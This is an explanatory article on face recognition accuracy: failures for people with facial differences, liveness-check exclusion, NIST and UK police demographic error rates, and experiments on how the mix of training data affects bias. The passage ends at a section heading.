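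We can probably infer little about disfigurement from these results, because cosmetic surgery tends to move a face towards common proportions. In a subset of 366 nose operations, Varghaei and colleagues found that 96.2 percent of patients moved closer to the textbook ideal on at least one of three measurements. A face may therefore be more like the training data after the operation than before. A burn or the removal of a tumour can make a face less like the training data.

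*A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* (2019) describes a small hospital trial that came closer to ordinary medical use. Staff used the app to identify 32 inpatients, who were five years old on average. The app recognised 31 of them, even after facial surgery, and failed on one whose face was covered by a compression bandage. None of these experiments measured how well a recogniser matches people with burns, severe scarring or facial palsy.

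### What people with facial differences report

The main evidence for those groups is people's own accounts. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) is a survey by Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with scars, birthmarks, craniofacial conditions and other facial differences. It had 60 respondents, mostly from the UK and the US. About 77 percent said their condition made their face asymmetric, and 58 percent said it affected how their face moved. For each technology, the percentages below cover only respondents who had tried it.

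| Technology | Never worked | Worked only occasionally | Always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| Banking and similar secure apps | 14% | 4% | 21% |
| Photo-sorting apps | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Phone unlocking | 8% | 14% | 19% |

The survey had no comparison group, and many people with ordinary faces also have trouble with e-gates. Face Equality International recruited respondents through social media and partner organisations, so people who had trouble may have been more likely to answer. The percentages therefore don't reliably show how common the failures are, but the survey does show that some people cannot use these systems at all.

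The individual comments better show what went wrong. One person with a small, receding jaw could not set up face unlocking because the phone kept asking them to raise their chin, which is a failure to enrol. Another said that a photo app had split their pictures among "about five different people", which sounds like false non-matches, although they had also transitioned and changed their hair. A third worried that their face would change too much before their passport expired. One respondent found that a photo app sorted their pictures better than other people's, perhaps because of a birthmark. A rare feature can make a person easier to recognise if the network has learned to use it.

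A survey like this can only count failures that people notice. People know at once when a gate rejects them, but they may never find out that their phone would also open for a stranger. The survey therefore can't reveal the kind of error that Rathgeb and colleagues found for Down syndrome. A person with Down syndrome might have no trouble unlocking a phone, yet face recognition might protect them poorly against another person with the condition, for instance at a workplace where several people with Down syndrome use the same door.

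Face recognition can also fail for reasons unrelated to the face, such as difficulty taking a usable selfie. Blanco-Gonzalo, Lunerti and colleagues (2018), in *Biometrics*, asked 41 people, 21 of them with physical or cognitive disabilities, to identify themselves to a mock cash machine in several ways. On the first visit, software found no face in about 17 percent of the pictures taken by people with hand or arm disabilities, against 3 percent in the comparison group. Many participants had difficulty holding the phone and framing their own face. Only five people had hand or arm disabilities. The face matcher was also an older kind without a neural network, so the error rates are out of date, but the difficulty of taking a usable selfie remains.

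### Blinking on command

Banks and border agencies often add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or video. Some checks ask the person to blink, smile or turn their head. A person who cannot close their eyelids fails a blink test, and adding more faces to the recogniser's training data would not help, because the blink test is separate from recognition. Face Equality International found hints that people whose conditions affect facial movement had more trouble across several technologies, and suggested liveness checks as one possible reason, but had too few responses to be sure.

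One such case reached India's highest court. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, went to a bank branch in July 2023 to open an account. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, staff insisted that she blink for the digital identity check, which she could not complete. KYC, or "know your customer", refers to the identity checks that Indian banks, phone companies and other businesses must carry out. She and other acid attack survivors sued, and the court heard their petition together with one from Amar Jain about access for people with visual impairments (Simte, 2025, *Access Denied?*).

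The Supreme Court of India decided *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) on 30 April 2025. LawFoyer's *Pragya Prasun & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* summarises the legal question as whether rules that require live photographs and liveness checks without an accessible alternative violate the rights of people with disabilities. The case was not about the accuracy of face matching. The court held that the state has a constitutional duty to close the digital divide and issued 20 directions to the government and the central bank, according to The Week's *'Digital access intrinsic component' SC directs inclusive KYC process for disabled* (2025).

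The directions quoted in Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* include an accessible alternative for completing the identity check. JurisHour's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive Digital KYC For Acid Attack Survivors* adds that businesses must display notices about the alternatives, their staff must receive disability training, and the central bank must monitor compliance.

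A liveness check that requires no movement would have avoided Prasun's problem, but it could still misjudge an unusual face. One respondent to the Face Equality International survey could not open a bank account because the app did not recognize them as human. Another could not complete a background check for a job because identity apps did not recognize their face as real.

### Other ways to prove identity

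The usual remedy is to let people prove their identity another way. In *Facial Recognition Technology Challenges for People with Facial Differences*, an article for Face Equality International, Buckley proposes fingerprints or voice recognition alongside more varied training data. In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also calls for backup systems that are easy to access. A backup helps whatever the cause of the failure, and it can be in place long before anyone collects enough photographs to retrain a network.

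Alternatives to the standard face check vary in how well they work. According to the website Interface, some apps offer one to people who cannot blink on request, for example because of scarring or Moebius syndrome, a condition that paralyses facial muscles, but it can be more cumbersome. One survey respondent was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office switched off face recognition for it. Another could not register with an online health service and could not find a person to help. At an e-gate the alternative is a border officer, and one traveller described dreading the questions about their face that usually follow. A respondent who had given up on face recognition for banking could not use fingerprint readers either.

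## How much do error rates differ between demographic groups?

Error rates are much easier to study by race, sex and age than for people with rare facial conditions, of whom few photographs exist. NIST runs its search tests with 858,098 photographs of people whose sex and country of birth are on record, and the differences it finds are still large in 2026. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk given in June by a NIST scientist, showed results for an algorithm that falsely matches young men from Ghana about 15 times as often as young men from Poland. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps remained in the latest results from FRTE, NIST's ongoing evaluation. Yet the best algorithms now make so few mistakes on good photographs that one of them, in a UK test, made none for any group at a well-chosen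 threshold.

### How NIST compares groups

Developers from any country can submit algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs it does not release. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that the overall false match rate (FMR) is 0.003 percent, or 3 in 100,000. It then divides people into 50 groups by sex, five regions of birth and five age bands, and measures the FMR at that threshold when comparing different people in the same group. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records don't include. Both photographs in every pair are high-quality portraits, so bad lighting should contribute little to the differences between groups.

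A chart in Grother's talk shows the false match rate (FMR) of the algorithm innovatrics_011 for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries. The rate is lowest for two men from Russia, at about 1 in 40,000. It is 1 in 24,000 for two men from Poland, 1 in 3,700 for two from India, 1 in 2,600 for two from Mexico, and 1 in 1,600 for two from Vietnam. The highest rate, 1 in 1,550 for two men from Ghana, is about 26 times the Russian rate. If one man is from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate is about 1 in a million, but somebody who borrows a passport will probably choose one with a face like their own.

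The range is wider when people are grouped by age and sex as well as country. A second chart in the talk does this for six countries, using an algorithm called mt_003. Among strangers of the same country, sex and age band, the FMR runs from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 150, a ratio of roughly 500. In all six countries, and for both sexes, people over 65 had the highest rate. The two charts cover different groups, so the ratios of 26 and 500 don't show that one algorithm's error rates are more even than the other's.

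Gaps of this size also existed in 2019, when NIST found differences between groups in most of the algorithms it tested. According to NIST's full report, false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The leading algorithms have become much more accurate overall since then, but the ratios between groups can still be as large.

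Searches can show bigger gaps than one-to-one comparisons, because the make-up of the gallery matters too. In one example that NIST picked out in December 2025, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. In another, it was about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. In the most even example, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

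NIST warns against applying these figures to other galleries. Its own gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to hit a similar face. A rough correction is to divide each group's rate by the number of women from that group in the gallery. This assumes that nearly all false matches occur within a group and that each comparison adds the same small risk. The ratio of 200 for East Asian women then falls to about 60, and the ratio of 19 for West African women rises to about 50.

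### One set of error rates, several ratios

The ratio of the worst error rate to the best is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the best group's rate, which chance can change a lot because errors in that group are so rare. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard for such tests, prescribes two other measures. The first is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates (for five groups, the fifth root of the product of their rates). The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the errors.

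The size of the gap depends heavily on what the worst error rate is compared with. Among the five rates in Grother's chart for men from Poland, India, Mexico, Vietnam and Ghana, the worst is about 15 times the best, 2.3 times the geometric mean and 1.6 times the ordinary average. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

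All of these measures also leave out how common the errors are. Suppose one algorithm falsely matches 1 in a million pairs from group A and 10 in a million from group B, while a much worse algorithm falsely matches 1,000 and 10,000 in a million. The ratio is 10 in both cases, but group B gets 9 more false matches per million comparisons than group A with the first algorithm and 9,000 more with the second. The smaller gap would hardly matter when someone unlocks a phone or uses a passport gate, which involves one comparison at a time, but it could matter in a search through millions of faces.

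### Missed matches have a different pattern

NIST runs a separate test for the false non-match rate (FNMR), which is how often an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person. The test compares good portraits with medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks, with the threshold set so that the overall false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000. Bad lighting can cause missed matches whatever the training data, so a high FNMR among dark-skinned travellers is weaker evidence of a gap in that data than a high FMR on good portraits.

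If a group's scores are higher for both genuine and impostor pairs, the group gets more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Whether this is an advantage depends on the use. A passport gate will wrongly reject the group's members less often, but other people will also find it easier to use their passports.

### The algorithm on the UK's police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 searches a month, typically with a picture from CCTV or a phone, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The official test of it is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute.

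The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, which had equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. It included the volunteer in the gallery for 3,513 searches and left them out for 3,914. Most of the volunteers' photographs were of good quality, and none were from CCTV.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91 percent, which left little room for groups to differ. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person isn't in the gallery, so this figure doesn't measure false positives. To measure those, the laboratory varied the threshold. In the table below, the hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person, and the other columns give the FPIR.

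| Threshold | Hit rate, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

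The figures that the news site DIGIT and others quoted come from the row for 0.80. An operator who knew only the overall FPIR of 2.7 percent would not know that one search in ten for a black woman outside the gallery returned a stranger, while almost no such search for a white person did. The FPIR at the same threshold also varied with age; it was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

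At 0.80, the false positive rate for black subjects is more than 100 times the rate for white subjects, but this ratio is very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04 percent corresponds to about one false positive among all the searches for 168 volunteers, so a second one could have halved the ratio. The standard error of the white rate is also 0.04 percent, as happens when one person accounts for all the errors. It is much more certain that the groups differ, since the laboratory calculated a probability below 0.1 percent of seeing such a gap by chance.

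As in the invented example of crowding, a stricter threshold lowers every group's error rate but increases the ratio between groups. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio between the rates for black and white subjects grows from about 4 to more than 100, while the difference shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but more searches missed people who were in the gallery. The hit rate was 97.9 percent for Asian subjects, 91.3 percent for white subjects and 86.9 percent for black subjects. Asian subjects had more false positives than white subjects at 0.80 and fewer misses at 0.90, which could be because their scores were higher for genuine and impostor pairs alike. Higher scores can't explain why black subjects had more of both errors than white subjects. The algorithm seems to separate genuine from impostor pairs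 less well for black subjects, and no choice of threshold would correct that. Some of the misses may come from lighting, because most photographs were taken without controlled light.

In a police search, a false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image, so each group's share of false positives also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37 percent of the wrong top candidates were black women and 4 percent were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, black women made up 9 percent and white men 29 percent. Most arrests in England and Wales are of white men, so white men can make up many of the false matches even though a search for a white man is much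 less likely to produce one than a search for a black woman.

### How the police chose their threshold

UK police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces. The council learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and those aged 40 and under. It raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

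It is hard to tell from those two percentages how many correct matches the police had lost. Some of the missing results would have been correct and others false, and Wilding and Boffey don't report how many there were of each. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. CCTV pictures usually give lower genuine scores than good photographs, so the loss of correct matches in real searches could have been much larger. The council could have measured this loss by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcome of each case.

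The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the algorithm returns the true match in over 99 percent of searches where the database contains one. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, because the hit rate at 0.85 was only 97.4 percent. The police also search about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory did, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

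Trained staff and an investigator must check each possible match, and the Home Office relies on them to catch mistakes. The laboratory did not test how well they do this. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only that month. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that no one had told the regulator earlier.

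The software was also an old version that Cognitec released in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the company has since lowered its FMR in NIST's tests for the group with the most false matches, West African women aged 65 and over. NIST resets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall FMR, so a lower rate for the worst group means that the false matches are spread more evenly.

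### Other algorithms on the same faces

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. Every search for someone in the gallery returned the right person first, with a score of at least 3,981. Searches for people not in the gallery never produced a score above 3,051. Idemia's scoring scale is unrelated to Cognitec's. Any threshold between those two scores therefore gave no errors for any group.

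Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the overall FPIR was 5 percent, with 9.1 percent for black women and 3.2 percent for white women. At 7,727, the hit rate was 90.2 percent for black women and 98.3 percent for Asian men. The algorithm gives different groups somewhat different scores, but its genuine and impostor scores are so far apart that these differences need not cause errors. Eliminating false positives would mean missing 13 percent of the black people in the gallery with Cognitec's algorithm and none with Idemia's.

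That result may not hold on the real database. The laboratory found the error-free range from the scores of the same 401 people, only 60 of whom were black women. Even if 5 percent of black women would trigger a false match at such a threshold, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The photographs were also better than most CCTV images, and the real gallery is far larger. The Home Office intends to monitor the service in use and adjust the settings if necessary.

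Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The laboratory tested a live recognition algorithm, Corsight's Apollo 4, on watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63. The groups were so small that a real but modest difference could easily have failed to reach significance. According to *National Physical Laboratory*, Biometric Update's page of news about the institute, Essex Police had paused its live face recognition over possible accuracy and bias risks before evaluations of Corsight's software appeared.

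In an earlier test of the NEC algorithm that London's police use, false positives also rose at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and a significant imbalance between groups appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A claim that an algorithm is unbiased therefore means little without the threshold, and it holds only if the police use that threshold.

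### Remote identity checks in the United States

Most people encounter face recognition when they verify their identity, and the error they notice is a false rejection. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products with the US General Services Administration. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their identity card and take a selfie, once for each product. The researchers gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

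| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin for group differences (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black users and users with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None reported |

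Fatima and colleagues called a product inequitable if any group's rejection rate fell outside a set margin. They calculated the margins by resampling the participants many times, so that a difference due to chance would rarely count. A product can still pass with a sizeable gap between groups. One product, Badger, could have rejected 22 percent of one group and 7 percent of another, about three times the rate, without failing.

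These rates are much higher than the FNMRs in most tests of face recognition alone, because each product also has to obtain usable pictures, check the card and decide whether the selfie shows a live person, and a failure at any step counts as a rejection. Dingo's higher rejection rate for black users could come from the matcher, the liveness check or phone cameras that underexpose dark skin. The study did not include impostors, so it did not measure whether products with fewer rejections let more impostors through. The results also leave out people who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons.

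A face recognition system can have equal error rates across demographic groups and still work poorly. Hedgehog, for example, rejected more than half of all genuine users, so a government agency that adopted it would shut out many people in every group.

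## Are the differences caused by missing training data?

A network can make more errors on one group because of the training data, the test photographs or the faces themselves, and measuring the gap more precisely does not show which of these is the cause. The best test is to train the same kind of network several times on the same number of people and photographs, changing only how many people come from each group. If missing data causes errors, the network should be worse at recognising a group that was left out. Giving every group an equal share should then make the error rates equal, unless something else also contributes.

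Leaving a group out of the training data has usually raised the error rate on that group's faces, sometimes steeply. Training on equal shares of each group has narrowed some gaps but not closed them, so missing data is one cause among several.

### Which faces do the common training sets lack?

Companies seldom say what they trained on, so audits cover public datasets, which consist mostly of celebrity photos. East Asia and India together contribute 8 percent of commonly used training data but have 44 percent of the world's people, according to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019). *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) reported that women make up only about 27 percent of the MS1MV2 dataset.

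In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rate the skin tone of faces on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and applied it to several widely used datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2. None had a substantial share of tones 6 to 10, and tone 1 was scarce too. The same was true of FairFace, although its makers had set out to balance racial groups.

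These estimates are rough. On test photographs of new people, the network chose the same tone as the human annotator 43 percent of the time and came within one step 87 percent of the time. Strong light can also make very dark skin look several steps lighter. Even so, a shortage that covers half the scale in every dataset is probably real.

### Algorithms from different countries

If training data matters, algorithms from different parts of the world should do best on different faces. They did in a 2006 NIST test, where algorithms from East Asia did better than Western ones on Asian faces and worse on white faces.

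*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found the same pattern. Most algorithms had an unusually high false match rate on East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not. CPO Magazine's *NIST Face Recognition Study Finds That Algorithms Vary Greatly* also reports that Chinese algorithms tended to be more accurate on East Asian faces.

The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST states in its report that it did not analyze cause and effect. Chinese developers may also have tested their algorithms on East Asian faces and chosen the version that worked best on them.

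Even so, the faces and photographs cannot explain the whole pattern, because every algorithm was tested on the same ones. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reproduces NIST's summary of another part of the test, a search through 1.6 million FBI mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The algorithms whose results differed least between groups were also among the most accurate.

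### What happens when a group is left out?

Klare, Burge and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), before neural networks became standard. They used mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office and an algorithm that describes small patches of the face, then learns which combinations of these descriptions distinguish people. They trained one version on about 8,000 white people, another on about 8,000 black people, and a third on an equal mix of black, white and Hispanic people. The figures below are the share of genuine pairs that each version accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent.

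| Training set | Black people | White people | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Equal mix | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Black people only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |

Changing the training set greatly altered the gap but did not reverse it. Even the version trained without white faces did slightly better on white faces. Klare and colleagues also tested two methods that use fixed rules instead of learning from examples. Both accepted fewer genuine pairs of black people than of white people, by 5.2 and 2.1 percentage points. Missing training data cannot explain those gaps, so something about the faces or the mugshots must have made black people harder for these methods to recognise.

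Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) did a much larger experiment with neural networks in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They made 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and varied the shares of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. They tested the networks on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark with 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. The network has to decide whether each pair shows one person or two, so guessing would get about half right. The table gives the accuracy of ArcFace networks for eight of the 89 mixtures.

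| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Caucasian | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| ¼ African, ¾ Caucasian | 74.8% | 72.5% | 83.7% | 76.7% |
| ½ African, ½ Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
| All African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| All Asian | 55.7% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| All Indian | 58.4% | 66.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| ¼ of each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
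| ¼ African, ¾ Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% |

Accuracy on African faces was much lower when the training set had no African people than when it had a minority of them. When Gwilliam and colleagues replaced a quarter of an all-Caucasian training set with African people, accuracy on African faces rose by 8.3 percentage points, while accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by only 0.5. Replacing another quarter raised accuracy on African faces by just 1.6 more points. A smaller share also helped, with accuracy on African faces at 70.8 percent when 667 of the 5,000 people in the training set were African and 60 percent were Caucasian.

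The results for Asian faces don't fit this account. The network trained only on Caucasian faces did better on Asian faces (73.1 percent) than the network trained only on Asian faces (66.0 percent). It also did better on Indian faces than the network trained only on Indian faces, though by a smaller margin. It seems that what a network learns from one group can transfer well to another, and that a network learns more from some training photographs than from others.

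The source of the photographs may explain part of this. Gwilliam and colleagues drew their training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, which Wang and Deng built with 7,000 people from each group. Wang and Deng took most of them from an existing celebrity collection, but it had too few Asian and Indian people, so they downloaded more through Google. Gwilliam and colleagues found that African and Caucasian faces were framed similarly in the training and test photographs, but Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs, which made those photographs poorer preparation for the test.

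*Frequency Matters* reports a different result with the same collection. Leaving any one of the four groups out of training sharply reduced accuracy on that group. Leaving out Caucasian faces made accuracy more equal across the groups, but only because it lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces, which had been the highest.

The results of the two experiments can both be right. Gwilliam and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so when they left out Asian people, they replaced them with other people. *Frequency Matters* removed a quarter of the people from the training set and did not replace them. The smaller training set would lower accuracy on every group, but it would not by itself explain why accuracy fell most for the left-out group.

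We can't infer much about rare facial conditions from either experiment. The smallest group in the experiments on race and sex made up 10 percent of the training set, whereas people with Down syndrome would make up only about 0.1 percent of a perfectly representative one, or about 85 people in 85,000. Nobody has measured how much a recogniser would improve if its training set had a few dozen people with Down syndrome instead of none.

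### Equal shares do not give equal errors

When each of the four groups made up a quarter of the training set, Gwilliam and colleagues' network got 80.7 percent of Caucasian pairs right but only 71.7 percent of African and Asian pairs. The most even of the 89 results came from a training set that was a quarter African and three quarters Asian, with accuracy between 70.2 and 72.1 percent for all four groups. But this is hardly a success, since no group did better than it had with equal shares, and Caucasian faces did much worse.

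Gwilliam and colleagues recommend training on slightly more African faces than an equal split would give. They measure unevenness by the variance, the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean. Raising the African share from 25 to 30 percent cut the variance from 13.5 to 8.2 and left average accuracy almost unchanged. Much of that drop could be chance, because a mixture with 28 percent African faces had a variance of 12.2. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figure, since the variance was also below 10 with African shares of 40 and 60 percent. These networks were far less accurate than commercial ones, and the best mixture for a training set of 5,000 people may not be the best for one of a million.

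Wang and Deng compared their balanced collection with a larger one, BUPT-Globalface, in which the groups are about as common as in the world's population. With an ArcFace network, balancing reduced the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates on RFW from 2.3 to 1.6, mainly because the error rate on Caucasian faces rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent. The rate on African faces barely changed (from 6.1 to 6.0 percent). The balanced collection is also smaller (1.3 million photographs instead of 2 million), which probably raised the error rates for all groups and hid some of the benefit of balance.

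In another experiment, they kept the training set at 12,000 people but raised the Caucasian share from 40 to 70 percent and cut every other group's share from 20 to 10 percent. Accuracy on African faces fell from 84.2 to 83.0 percent. Halving a group's share therefore reduced accuracy much less than removing the group had in the other experiments.

More recently, *SynthFaces* (2026) presented a balanced training set of computer-generated faces. On average over five tests, the largest error ratio between racial groups was 1.10 for a network trained on this set, compared with 1.53 for one trained on another artificial set. The balanced set also gave lower overall accuracy. The two sets differ in how the faces were generated, so balance may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

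### Men and women

The experiments on sex give the clearest evidence that balancing the training data is not enough to remove the differences. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues trained two networks on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of photographs of each sex. In both networks, the scores of genuine and impostor pairs still lay closer together for women than for men, so women were harder to tell apart.

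In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) then varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. Each training set had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million photographs from MS1MV2. They tested the networks on mugshots. The table shows the false non-match rate (FNMR) at an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

| Women in the training set | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
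|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |

Leaving one sex out of the training data clearly increases errors on that sex. A network trained without men rejected 9.09 percent of white men's genuine pairs. When men made up a quarter of the training set, the rate was 1.41 percent. As with African faces, most of the benefit came from raising the group's share from zero to a quarter.

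When the training set had equal shares of women and men, white women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was more than three times that of white men. White women's FNMR was lowest when the training set contained only women, but even then it was higher than white men's with any training set that included men. The gap between the sexes was smallest when women made up 75 percent of the training set, partly because men's errors had increased.

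Balancing a collection by removing photographs can hurt the group it is meant to help. MS1MV2 has about 59,600 men and 22,500 women. When the researchers removed 37,000 men to make the numbers equal and trained with a margin loss, the FNMR for white women rose from 0.61 to 0.91 percent, even though they removed no photographs of women. Training on the extra men had apparently also helped the network recognise women. With an ordinary loss without a margin, however, the balanced set worked better for both sexes.

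The results of Klare and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their algorithm accepted 69.0 percent of women's genuine pairs when trained only on men and 71.5 percent when trained only on women. The version trained only on women accepted 85.0 percent of men's genuine pairs. One of the methods that learn nothing from examples had a larger gap, accepting 54.4 percent of genuine pairs for women and 74.0 percent for men. Klare and colleagues suggested makeup as one possible reason, because it can make two photographs of the same woman look less alike.

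### Lighting, skin tone and hair

If a gap shrinks when researchers change the test photographs but not the network, the part that disappears depends on the photographs. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied brightness this way in *Lights, Camera, Matching*. They compared genuine pairs of mugshots of white women with those of black women, leaving out men so that beards would not complicate the results. White women's pairs had lower scores on average, which would give white women more false non-matches at the same threshold.

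For each pair of photographs, the researchers measured how much the brightness of the face differed. They then matched each white woman's pair with a black woman's pair that had the same difference. They measured the gap between the groups as the distance between their average scores relative to the spread of the scores. Among the 10,000 matched pairs with the smallest brightness differences, the gap was 24 percent smaller than in the full set. Among the 1,000 with the smallest differences, whose two photographs were almost equally bright, it was 47 percent smaller.

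Overexposure seems to be a large part of the problem. Some photographs had a single dominant level of brightness, and for white women that level was often close to pure white, which hides the details of the face. When Pangelinan and colleagues selected pairs in which both photographs had more than one distinct level of brightness and at least one had several, the gap shrank by as much as 58 percent.

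These results show that lighting can create a large gap with no change in the training data, but they cover only genuine pairs. The same researchers had previously found more false matches when both photographs in a pair were underexposed or both were overexposed, so poor exposure could contribute to false matches too. Poor exposure is a less convincing explanation for the large gaps NIST finds on good portraits.

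Wang and Deng trained networks on their balanced collection, then added increasing amounts of blur and noise to the test photographs. Accuracy fell for both African and Caucasian faces, and the gap between them grew. They conclude that poor image quality harms recognition of darker-skinned people more. This may be true, but blur could also reduce accuracy more for African faces because the networks learned weaker features for them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

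The evidence that dark skin causes false matches is weak, although it is often blamed for them. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments on mugshots of African American men, which compared impostor pairs scoring just above a strict threshold with pairs from the middle of the range. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have included more of the darkest faces, but they did not, even when the experiment was repeated with colour-corrected photographs. This rules out a strong effect of skin tone within that group, but not an effect of lighting on genuine pairs.

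The same review also tested whether face shape explains the gap between men and women. Matching the sexes on the variation in face height, or on the ratio of width to height, made no visible difference to the scores. But the earlier comparison of women's and men's visible face area showed that hairstyle explained most of women's extra false non-matches, though not their extra false matches.

### Are some faces really more alike?

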